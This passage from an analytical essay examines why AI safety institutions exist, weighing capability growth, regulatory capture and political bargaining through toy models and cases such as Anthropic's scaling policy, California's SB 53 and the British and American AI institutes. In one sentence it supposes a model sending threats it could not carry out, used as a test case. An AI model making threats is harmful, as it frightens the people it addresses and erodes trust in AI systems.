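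Chibber's objections to Carling also apply to this argument, though not equally. War selects for military strength, and efficient production is only one source of that. Carling concedes that a large, technically backward empire may defeat a small, advanced rival. Similarly, a country with clumsy safety rules and many chips may beat a country with sensible rules and few chips, and the clumsy rules would then survive. Chibber also doubts that rulers would replace a whole system of production, since they would have to dismantle the relations that keep them in power. This objection is weaker for safety rules, because a legislature can amend a disclosure law without taking anyone's property. A Shanghai laboratory has also published a framework with capability thresholds much like those of the Western companies, and no state had to lose a war first.

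But competition of this kind is slow. Even over the long history he considers, Carling claims only a bias "weaker than a tendency but considerably stronger than nothing at all." If competition between states already shapes AI rules, it does so because officials expect it and write the rules accordingly, so the mechanism is deliberate design rather than selection.

### How safety could serve growth

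A growth-serving explanation also needs some concrete way in which safety measures help. Developers have described several.

A company can keep building stronger models only while governments let it, and they are more likely to let it if they think someone is managing the risks. Anthropic made a similar argument in October 2024, when it called for narrowly targeted regulation and warned that further delay could lead to badly designed, knee-jerk rules that would hamper progress without preventing catastrophes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in September 2023, might require it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic thought this would give it a direct incentive to solve the safety problems so that it could keep scaling its models. Here further growth is a reward for safety work, though not quite the purpose of it.

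Safety can also support capability growth by earning customers' trust. Businesses are reluctant to use a model that might leak their records or damage their software. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in December 2025 that she expected the market to reward safe AI and that no customer asks for a less safe product. If she is right, safety brings in revenue that pays for the computing power the next model needs.

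Safety work may also prevent accidents that would halt development. An accident at one company can turn the public against the whole industry, as nuclear operators found, so even a developer that doesn't care about the victims has a reason to avoid one. Dario Amodei's November 2026 argument that extraordinary care is the way to reach abundance can be read this way.

The last route is through the methods themselves, because some techniques that researchers developed to make models follow human intentions have also made them far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a set of models that it had trained further on people's judgements of which answers were better. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion but often didn't do what people asked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the point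 more generally in February 2023, when he called it a false dichotomy to talk about safety and capabilities separately.

These statements show that executives saw links between safety and growth, or at least wanted others to see them. The statements don't show which the executives cared about more, because someone who wanted safety for its own sake and had to persuade investors would say the same things.

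InstructGPT is the best-documented of the four cases but the least relevant to institutions. A company that can make its model more useful by training it on human judgements will do so without any framework, institute or law, so the route through methods explains why alignment techniques spread but does not explain the institutions. Customers' trust is more relevant, because a published policy or an outside audit can help a company show that its product is safe. Permission and the avoidance of halts bear most directly on laws and joint commitments, but their benefits go to every developer, including those that did nothing to earn them.

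### Five firms and one accident

In a simple model with invented numbers, five equal firms are each developing AI, and each would gain 15 capability points a year if nothing went wrong. Each year there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them causes a serious accident, after which the authorities halt all five for six months. In a halt, each firm would lose half a year's growth, or 7.5 points. The expected loss is therefore 20 per cent of 7.5, or 1.5 points a year, which leaves each firm with an expected gain of 13.5 points a year.

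A firm loses 0.6 points a year by adopting safeguards. If all five firms adopt them, the chance of an accident falls to 10 per cent and each firm's expected loss falls by 0.75 points, to 0.75. Each firm therefore comes out 0.15 points ahead, so safety serves growth in this model.

But if only one firm adopts safeguards, it lowers the chance of an accident by just two percentage points, assuming each firm contributes equally. The firm gives up 0.6 points to save 0.15, so it ends up 0.45 points worse off than if it hadn't adopted them. The other four firms also save 0.15 points each without giving up anything.

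| Firms with safeguards | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected growth with safeguards | Expected growth without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | 13.5 |
| 1 | 18% | 13.05 | 13.65 |
| 4 | 12% | 13.5 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 10% | 13.65 | – |

A firm also gains by dropping its safeguards once everyone has adopted them, going from 13.65 points to 14.1, again a difference of 0.45. Each firm grows faster without safeguards whatever the others do, but all of them would grow faster if they all adopted safeguards than if none did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the firms care only about their own growth and decide separately, none of them will adopt safeguards, so the shared benefit doesn't produce the institution even if every firm knows about it.

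Several things could lead a firm to adopt safeguards. If safeguards also won it enough customers to be worth more than 0.45 points a year, the firm would adopt them even if no other firm did. Customers' trust would then explain the adoption, and the shared accident would play no part in the explanation. A binding agreement could also lead firms to adopt safeguards, as could a law with penalties worth more than 0.45 points. With a law, we would also need to explain why a legislature passed it. The benefit to firms explains that only if the firms asked for the law or legislators wanted faster growth.

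The model also poses a problem for Bertram's mechanism. Suppose four of the firms are in a country that requires safeguards and the fifth is in a country that doesn't. The four firms grow by 13.5 points, the same as if no firm had adopted safeguards, while the foreign rival grows by 14.1. A government that cares only about its own firms' growth gains nothing from the law, and one that cares about its lead over the rival loses. Competition between states, which the mechanism expects to favour institutions that serve growth, here discourages one that would serve every firm's growth, because the foreign firm benefits from the safeguards without having to adopt them.

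These numbers could easily have been different, and the result is sensitive to them, especially to the length of the halt. If accidents halted the firms for one month instead of six, universal safeguards would save each firm only 0.125 points a year, while each would still lose 0.6 by adopting them. Safeguards would then slow growth even if every firm adopted them. The two effects balance at a halt of just under five months. If the authorities halted only the firm at fault, safeguards would slow growth even with a six-month halt, because each firm would save 0.15 points and lose 0.6.

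Politics mostly determines how long a halt lasts and how many firms it covers. Two countries with the same AI models and accident rates could therefore differ in whether safeguards serve growth, simply because one government reacts more harshly than the other. Cohen's condition about ideology rules this out. The model therefore supports a growth-serving explanation only if that explanation includes politics as well as capabilities.

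### The harm-control version

We can still start from capability growth but change the effect that is supposed to explain the institutions. As models become more capable they become more dangerous, and safety institutions of a certain kind exist because, given the capabilities already reached, they would keep the danger within bounds.

The best evidence for this version is that frontier safety frameworks deal chiefly with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company thinking mainly of sales would presumably build its policy around the failures customers meet most often, such as invented facts, offensive answers and leaked data. The frameworks look much more like the work of people who were worried about catastrophes, or who at least wanted to reassure others who were. Their rules on protecting model weights are weaker evidence, since a company has a commercial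 reason to stop thieves from copying its main product.

The harm-control version also requires less foresight. To design a safeguard that serves growth, someone has to predict how it will affect legislators, customers or the chance of a halt, and then how that will affect progress. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster needs only to believe that the safeguard makes it less likely. Executives and officials have reason to want this, because a pandemic would harm them too and many of them care about harm to others. Elster would call this explanation intentional rather than functional, but it would still explain the institutions by the control of harm.

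It can also explain safeguards that slow growth. In the version of the five-firm model with one-month halts, universal safeguards reduce the firms' combined growth by a net 2.375 points a year and prevent an average of one accident every ten years. A legislature that cared about the victims would still require the safeguards if it was willing to give up 23.75 points to prevent one accident. That is a little more than a year and a half of a single firm's growth, which would be a modest loss if the accident killed thousands of people.

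However, a danger does not by itself create a safeguard. Cohen's communities that perished for lack of a religion needed one as badly as the community that survived. Most of the people whom an AI accident would hurt do not work at AI companies and have little influence over them. Anyone who holds the harm-control explanation needs to show how the danger to them influences the people who write the rules, perhaps through elections, lawsuits, insurers or the convictions of a company's own staff. The firms in the model would ignore harm to outsiders unless something like this made them take it into account.

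Besides safeguards that slow growth, two kinds of cases would help distinguish the harm-control version from the growth-serving one. The first is serious harm that is unlikely to halt AI development. Suppose AI coding tools gradually filled public software with subtle flaws, and nobody could trace the resulting failures to any company. This would do a lot of damage but would probably never lead to a halt. If institutions exist because they serve growth, we would expect developers and governments to leave the problem alone, but if they exist to control harm, we would expect someone to act once researchers had found it. The second is a harmless event that could lead to a halt. Suppose a model did something alarming that hurt nobody, such as sending threats it had no means of carrying out. Under the growth-serving explanation, we would expect a strong response because the episode could frighten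 legislators, whereas under the harm-control explanation we would expect one only if the episode revealed a real danger.

### From best-suited to compatible

The thesis so far has been that safety institutions are as they are because they suit capability growth, but it hasn't specified how well they suit it. Critics of Cohen's theory have treated this question as important.

Chibber argues that Cohen must claim societies end up with the economic relations that are *best* for further development. At most points in history, several kinds of relations would have allowed production to develop. If the productive forces only exclude the relations that would stifle them, they can't explain why a society has one of the remaining kinds and not another. Erik Olin Wright, Andrew Levine and Elliott Sober, who otherwise sympathised with Cohen, gave up the claim that societies get the best relations because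 they could find no mechanism that reliably selects them. They kept the weaker claim that new relations will be compatible with further development.

Chibber thinks their arguments do not support even this. They say people want to reduce their toil and will keep any invention that does so. He replies that people want other things too. Peasants may gain nothing from a better plough if the lord takes the extra grain, and the lord may prefer a less productive estate if it leaves him firmly in charge. That leaves the minimal claim that new economic relations at least preserve the level of production already reached. Production may then stagnate for long periods, but it will seldom fall.

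Applied to AI, the best-suited claim would be that each government has the safety rules under which capabilities will grow fastest. This is hard to reconcile with the record, because California, Illinois, the European Union and China have different rules at the same level of capability. These rules could all be best for growth only if local conditions differed in just the way needed to make each set best in its own place. China's rules look more like a case of Chibber's lord. They are aimed mainly at content and security, and a government may accept slower progress in return for control over the model output its citizens see.

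The claim that lasting institutions must be compatible with capability growth is much easier to defend, because all of these rules leave room for that growth. But it explains less. As Chibber says of Cohen's theory, the looser the constraint, the more must be explained by the details of class struggle. For AI, growth would explain which institutions can last, and bargaining among companies, parties and governments would explain which of those a state has.

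The weaker claim also doesn't support the growth-serving explanation, because it is compatible with institutions that do nothing for growth or even slow it slightly. The fact that every surviving safety institution leaves room for growth may explain why we see no permanent bans, but it doesn't explain why anyone set up testing institutes or passed disclosure laws.

The clearest prediction from the compatible claim is still that no government with a leading developer in its territory will keep a rule that stops frontier development altogether. It would repeal the rule, grant exemptions, or watch the developer move elsewhere. To test this, we have to say how long a stop must last to count against the prediction, since a defender could otherwise dismiss any stop as temporary. A reasonable threshold would be a year in which the law prevented every leading developer from training a more capable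 model. Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more falls far short of that, and it is also one company's own decision.

If capability growth explains these institutions, we should also expect companies and governments to loosen the parts that threaten growth and leave the less burdensome parts alone. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to keep its less burdensome safeguards and drop its unilateral promise fits this fairly well. But we would equally expect that decision if the company was protecting its profits, so it doesn't support the growth explanation over one based on interests.

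Wright, Levine and Sober also claim that a society is more likely to move to relations that help production than to slip back. The corresponding claim for AI would be that reforms remove obstacles to growth more often than they add them. The laws of 2025 and 2026 don't support this, since California, New York and Illinois all added duties, though none heavy enough to threaten growth. This evidence supports the compatible claim more as a limit on how strict the rules can become than as a forecast of their direction.

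The bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, so passing one would allow a proper test of this limit. If one passes and the compatible claim is right, officials will use the power to delay or change particular models, but not to hold the whole field at its current level for years.

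## The case that company interests explain the institutions

According to the interest explanation, safety institutions exist because they profit the companies that shaped them. The case for it starts from examples like Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety policy. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same changes.

Economists worked out most of this argument decades ago, using oil refiners, truckers and chemical plants as examples. An industry may persuade the state to keep its rivals out, profit from a rule that campaigners want for moral reasons, or adopt mild limits on itself to avoid stricter government regulation.

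### Regulation that an industry acquires

George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." His argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. If the state gave an industry a cash subsidy, new firms would enter to share it. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to ask for control over entry. His example is the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. He estimated that the industry would have valued $2.5 billion in cash just as highly, but refiners would have had to share the cash with new firms.

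Stigler argues that a democracy would agree to this because each voter loses too little from such a rule to bother studying it, while the industry gains a great deal and can offer a political party votes, money and campaign work. If a representative turns down ten large industries, all ten will try to replace him with someone more obliging, and the public will not reward him enough to make up for it.

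Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, so he expected strict limits where rail journeys were short, and looser ones where many farmers had trucks or the roads were good. All three patterns appeared in the data. Together they accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker, and he admitted that it was not robust.

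Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although people now treat it as the origin of the idea. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a softer version of the theory, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule may improve health or safety and still help large firms against small ones. American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and an established company can bear that cost far more easily than a small innovator. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs also drove many small banks out of business.

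Under Peltzman's version, we cannot conclude that an AI safety law fails to control harm, or that it exists to help the largest developers, just because it does help them.

The closest AI counterpart to an import quota would be a licence required to train a powerful model. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, but companies don't need permission to enter the business. If the leading developers had wanted to limit entry, as Stigler thought every industry does, and had been strong enough to get whatever law they wanted, we would expect these laws to include such a licence.

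The cost of compliance could still keep rivals out, because much of it is fixed. Suppose it costs $10 million a year to write the documents, track incidents and pay auditors. This would add 0.5% to the costs of a company that spends $2 billion a year on training, and 50% to the costs of one that spends $20 million. But these laws are aimed at companies that train the most capable models, so the smaller company would probably pay nothing.

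The exemption is poor evidence that large firms had no say in the law, because politicians look after small firms even in schemes that large ones want. Under the oil import scheme that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Stigler thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, because they have votes and sympathetic representatives. An exemption based on size is still good evidence against the claim that a law exists to shut out small firms.

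### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described joining the US government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, and finding that many of them already knew it. He also found that companies did not always oppose the expensive rules he was reviewing, and that some feared he might succeed in removing them.

Yandle's example is laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support them because they make money selling illegal drinks to people who can't buy legal ones that day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for the laws. The two groups don't have to cooperate or like each other.

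In Yandle's account, regulators have interests too. They want to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement costs low and stay on good terms with legislators, so they tend to prefer simple, uniform rules. This could explain some features of AI safety laws even if no company influenced them. An official can easily check whether a developer has published a framework or reported an incident within 72 hours, but checking whether a model is safe is much harder.

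The theory also concerns whether regulation lasts. Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014) quotes Yandle's later claim that durable social regulation "evolves when it is demanded by both of two distinctly different groups." Applied to AI, this would mean that a safety law is unlikely to last if only campaigners or only companies want it. Yandle expected firms to abandon a protective rule when new technology made it a burden to them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

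Profit could sustain a safety law through the kind of feedback that Elster required, with the law's effect on rivals helping to keep it in place. A developer that has already hired compliance staff and built a reporting system has paid much of the cost of complying, while a later rival still has to pay it. Repeal would spare the rival that expense, so the established developer has a reason to defend the law, even if it opposed the law at first.

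The R Street Institute, an American think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, applies Yandle's theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and says it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking capture. The leading developers, however, might well want the state to protect them from competition. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Because officials depend on the leading developers for technical knowledge, those firms would also have a chance to shape the rules.

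This gives developers a motive and an opportunity, but the think tank doesn't identify a rule that a developer obtained in this way. The motive also doesn't fit the laws very well. If each leading company's main competitors are the other four or five, a law that places the same duties on all of them doesn't protect any of them from the others. It would help them only against companies that are large enough to be covered but too small to afford compliance easily, and there may not be many of those.

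In Yandle's example, a Sunday closing law shuts down the bootleggers' legal competitors and leaves the bootleggers alone, since they are breaking the law anyway. But a developer that supports an AI safety law has to obey it, so it profits only if its rivals pay more to comply than it does or if the law prevents something worse.

### Self-regulation that heads off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models how companies restrain themselves to avoid a law they would like less. The paper is about pollution, but the model's structure is general. Companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. The companies then produce and sell their goods under the restraints that result.

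Campaigning is expensive, because people have to learn about the problem, find one another and agree on what to demand. Companies can exploit this. Let *U*(*V*) be what the public gains from voluntary restraint at level *V*, *U*(*L*) what it would gain from a law that brought restraint to level *L*, and *c* the cost of the campaign. The public will stay at home if

*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*L*) − *c*.

Companies can therefore offer less than a law would require, as long as the gap is too small to make campaigning for the law worthwhile.

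In a simple example with invented numbers, a campaign would lead to a law that sets AI safeguards at level 6. Each level is worth 10 to the public and costs the companies 8, so the law would cost them 48.

| Cost of a campaign | Public's net gain from campaigning | Voluntary level that prevents it | Cost to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6 | 48 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | 32 |
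| 40 | 20 | 2 | 16 |
| 60 or more | 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

If campaigning for a law is cheap, companies must restrain themselves almost as much as the law would in order to prevent it, so they save little by doing so. If campaigning is very expensive, they don't need to do anything to prevent the law. Between these extremes, companies should regulate themselves more strictly as campaigning gets cheaper.

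In the full model, voluntary restraint also changes the political fight over a law that would follow. The public would push less hard for the law and the companies would resist it harder, but total restraint after a law would still be higher than if the companies had done nothing beforehand. This improves the public's fallback, so companies have to offer more than the table implies. Under certain assumptions about lobbying, Maxwell and colleagues find that both sides are then better off than if they had fought.

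As with the safeguards in the five-firm example, each company would like the others to exercise the restraint that prevents legislation. When companies can't coordinate, pre-empting legislation works over a narrower range of campaign costs, though it can still work if every company knows that its own contribution is decisive. This gives companies a reason to make safety promises jointly, as they did at the Seoul summit in 2024.

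To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues examined releases of 17 toxic chemicals in the American states between 1987 and 1992. Releases fell by 40 per cent, although no regulation covered these chemicals. The researchers measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. People who care about pollution may choose to live in cleaner states, so the researchers predicted each state's membership from other facts, such as its level of education and how it voted, and used that prediction in the analysis. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods that the main polluting industries shipped.

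Other evidence supports the same conclusion. From 1987 companies had to report their releases, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989, which made campaigning easier. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases of the 17 chemicals. These releases fell by 42 per cent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 per cent for the other chemicals that companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues read the request as a possible sign that regulation was coming.

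The result supports the model, but it doesn't show what managers were thinking. Conservation groups can also embarrass a company, influence its customers or recruit its employees, any of which might reduce pollution without the threat of a law. Well-educated states may also have newer factories. The researchers had no figures from before 1987, so they could not say how much of the decline the reporting requirement caused.

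Maxwell and colleagues assume that companies can't undo their restraint, for instance because they have built cleaner equipment into their plants. This is the model's main weakness when applied to AI, because a company can rewrite its safety framework once campaigners stop pressing it. A public that understood this would give such promises less weight. Promises meant to pre-empt legislation should then be strictest when legislation seems likely and weaken as the threat fades. Anthropic cited a hostile political climate when it dropped its unilateral promise, which fits this prediction, but its other reasons had nothing to do with pre-emption.

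The leading companies already had frameworks when California passed SB 53 in 2025, so the frameworks didn't prevent the law, but they may have made it milder. In the model, self-regulation reduces what a law adds, and SB 53 added rather little to what many developers were already doing. To know whether the frameworks caused this, we would need to know what California would have required without them.

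### Studies of influence on AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024, they spoke with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

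The paper defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. This excludes bad laws that companies did not influence and good laws that they helped to write. However, applying the definition requires a view of the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve.

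Experts in 15 of the interviews thought companies had an important influence on which problems and remedies officials discuss, known as agenda-setting. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Even so, most did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, which is nearly the opposite of what Stigler's theory of entry barriers would predict.

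Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One, an economist, said that building regulatory barriers doesn't apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." The other thought developers had not yet built enough of a business to start protecting it, a view that was more plausible in early 2024 than it is now.

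A former congressional staffer gave the most useful version of the interest explanation, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would avoid spending more on compliance, and their competitors would have to catch up. An executive at a think tank worried that announcements like the Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023 "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". About a year and a half later, SB 53 required much of what large companies were already doing.

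These observations were shrewd, but they don't establish capture. That would also require showing that companies caused the resemblance and that a different law would have served the public better. The interviews record informed opinion and don't trace any change in the law's text to a company's request.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, count many more things as signs of capture. They list 27 mechanisms, which include lobbying and political donations but also exaggerated claims about technology, sponsorship of conferences and disregard of existing law. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They also recorded the arguments that appeared alongside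 the mechanisms, and the most common was that regulation stifles innovation.

Two researchers read each article independently. At first they chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed in part on 44, and had no mechanisms in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they settled on a final list or dropped the item. The choice of articles also greatly affected the counts. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles researchers had collected, but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The list of mechanisms is more useful than the counts, which reflect news coverage and coding as much as company behaviour.

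Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not show whether these mechanisms affected regulation. Their study mostly records companies resisting, evading or trying to weaken rules. If the companies succeeded, their interests explain why there is less AI regulation than there might have been, but not why regulation or safety institutions exist.

### What companies asked for, and who pays

The same pattern appears in the EU. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Another said that 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered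 in 2023 were with industry. The attempts to change the Act were specific requests from companies that wanted fewer duties, and none was for a safety institution.

The EU's Code of Practice is better evidence for the interest explanation. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that successive drafts, written with industry participation, became weaker until human rights protections were optional. The duty to have a safety framework survived, and most leading developers already had one. This is roughly what we would expect if companies accepted the duties they already met and resisted unfamiliar ones. But we would also expect it if the drafters wanted as many companies as possible to sign a voluntary code, or thought catastrophic risks were more urgent. Records of what each company asked for between drafts, and how the drafters responded, would help decide between these explanations.

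American state AI safety laws fall mainly on the large developers that could best afford to lobby against them. Publishing a framework adds little work for a company that already has one. Incident reports are a greater burden because a company has to admit its failures to the state. The annual audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires are the hardest to explain by profit, because every covered developer will pay for them and an auditor may find something embarrassing. A company might welcome an audit that a careless rival would fail, but only if it were fairly sure of its own controls.

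Many AI companies have opposed regulation. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and the researchers add that companies supporting regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Large developers also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that preceded SB 53. Companies that want some regulation openly disagree with the others. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that Anthropic has funded a political group that supports AI guardrails, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs a rival group, and that the two groups disagree about whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI.

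The interest explanation can hold even when an industry is divided. The railways and the truckers were divided too, and Stigler's theory explains why the railways got what they wanted. But anyone defending the explanation has to name the companies that won and show what they gained. Some developer's support for each law is not enough evidence, since almost any law will suit somebody. If most of the industry opposed a law and it passed anyway, company interests are more likely to explain why it was mild than why it passed.

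The interest explanation can hold even if everyone involved is sincere. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums, which investors and cloud providers supply because they expect a return. A company whose safety policy seriously threatened that return would have trouble paying for its next model, whatever its executives believed. Over time, this selection would leave frontier companies with policies their investors can accept. It could explain why expensive promises do not last, but not why companies made them.

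### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also said the company had kept staff aligned with the Democrats to lobby for the Biden administration's AI agenda. Pigman reported the accusation in a February 2026 article about Anthropic's $20 million gift to the group that supports guardrails. Anthropic said it made the gift because few organised efforts existed to mobilise people who understand what is at stake in AI, while "vast resources" had gone to organisations that oppose such efforts.

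Some evidence supports Sacks. Anthropic has called for regulation and says its policy helped inform SB 53. When it warned in 2024 that delay might lead to worse rules, it came close to openly stating the motive in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Its chief executive has also lobbied for a ban on selling Nvidia's powerful chips to China. Such a ban could hold back foreign rivals far more than any reporting requirement, so it looks more like Stigler's control of entry than SB 53 does.

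None of this distinguishes a company that seeks profit from one that is worried about dangerous AI. Both would want rivals to follow the same rules they do, and both might want to keep chips from a competitor they did not trust. Sacks spoke for an administration that wanted light regulation, and Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture often serve the accuser. The accuser's interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but not to assume the charge is false.

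Better evidence would come from cases where profit and safety conflict. Sacks's charge would look much stronger if Anthropic asked legislators to remove a safeguard that was costly to it but keep one that was costly mainly to others. The charge would look weaker if Anthropic supported a rule that cost it more than it cost its rivals and brought no obvious commercial return. The Illinois audits may provide such a case when they begin in 2028, because the covered developers will know what the audits cost them and will have a reason to ask the legislature for changes.

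## The case that political power and organised advocates explain the institutions

AI companies, presidents, governors, charitable funders, researchers and voters have all fought over AI safety rules, and the companies have sometimes lost. According to the power explanation, these fights shape the rules. Two American political scientists, Jack Knight and Terry Moe, explained how such fights produce institutions.

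### Rules as by-products of conflict

Knight (1992), in *Institutions and Social Conflict*, argued that institutions are mostly by-products of conflict over who gains. People bargaining over a rule usually want a better share for themselves, and the rule results from their bargaining. That rule may leave everyone better off than having no rule, as in Hindriks and Guala's theory, but the conflict determines which of several such rules people get.

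For Knight, the party with less to lose from a breakdown usually has the advantage. Suppose a developer and a legislature each prefer a settled rule to an endless dispute. The developer values a rule requiring published frameworks at 8 and a rule requiring outside audits at 4, and the legislature values them the other way round. Each can settle now for 4, or hold out for 8 and risk a breakdown, which is worth *d*. If a party thinks the other will give way with probability *p*, holding out is worth more on average when

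8*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) > 4.

If a breakdown is worth nothing to the legislature, it should hold out only if it thinks the developer is more likely than not to give way. If a breakdown is worth 3 to the developer, because it can carry on much as before, the developer should hold out even if it thinks the legislature has just over a one in five chance of giving way. Each side can work out the other's position, so the developer's threat to hold out is easier to believe than the legislature's, and the legislature will probably settle for published frameworks. They can reach this outcome without either side persuading the other that published frameworks make anyone safer.

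The same model explains why rules change. If a court case or an election makes a breakdown worse for the developer, the rule may change even though the danger from AI has stayed the same.

### Agencies that opponents help to design

Moe (1989), in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, applied a similar view to American government agencies. A group that wants a new agency rarely has enough votes to design it alone, so it has to compromise with opponents, who would like the agency to fail. The opponents may accept the agency in return for a structure that makes it weak, with divided authority, slow procedures and many opportunities for appeal.

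The 1970 law that created the federal workplace safety regulator is an example. Congress let the Labor Department set and enforce the rules, but gave research to an institute in another department and appeals to a separate commission.

An agency's supporters can also make it less effective. They know their opponents may win the next election, so they write detailed requirements that a hostile successor can't easily change, even if these hinder the agency's work. Moe expected presidents, by contrast, to want agencies that answer to the White House, because voters hold presidents responsible for the whole government.

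In Stigler's theory, the industry acquires the regulator and uses it, so the regulator should be good at something the industry wants, such as keeping rivals out. In Knight's theory, the winner need not be an industry. In Moe's theory, a regulator's opponents would prefer no regulator but settle for a feeble one. So a small budget and a muddled chain of command are poor evidence of capture in Stigler's sense, although people often cite them as such.

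### The British and American institutes

Britain's institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million in funding and chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

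The new name suggested a bigger change than actually took place. Much of the institute's technical work was already on weapons and cyberattacks, and it kept its researchers and continued testing models. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the institute still can't require anything of them. This may help explain why it has survived so easily, since companies have little reason to attack a body that has no power over them.

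The American institute also began in November 2023, when the Biden administration set it up within the Commerce Department without a law from Congress. In late 2024 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with its British counterpart. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on returning to office in January 2025, and the institute's first director left the following month. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary agreements with companies but directed it towards national security, technical standards and the evaluation of foreign models. Despite these changes, it was still testing models and publishing its findings in September 2025, when it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

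The greater damage came in 2026. The Associated Press reported that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now also its acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan, first reported by The Information in October, to have three of the center's senior officials report to two White House officials. Lutnick had invited those two to co-manage the center six months earlier. The center, now called CAISSI, publishes so little that outsiders can't easily tell how much testing it still does.

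Moe's theory fits part of this history. CAISI has little money, an uncertain chain of command and no law establishing it. But no coalition of opponents in Congress demanded these weaknesses, because Congress never voted on the center's design. Biden created the center without Congress, which allowed Trump to remake it the same way. Industry sabotage doesn't explain the weaknesses very well either, since OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

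Moe's point about presidents fits best. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to the White House. Moving them there could even protect the public better, if it gets warnings to decision-makers sooner. It is harder to see how ending publication would protect the public. Secrecy might be sensible for details that would help an attacker, but that would justify omitting passages rather than stopping the reports.

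Congress may yet provide a better test of Moe's theory. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the center into law. If the bill advances further, its opponents will have a chance to bargain over the center's structure.

### Funders, researchers and advocates

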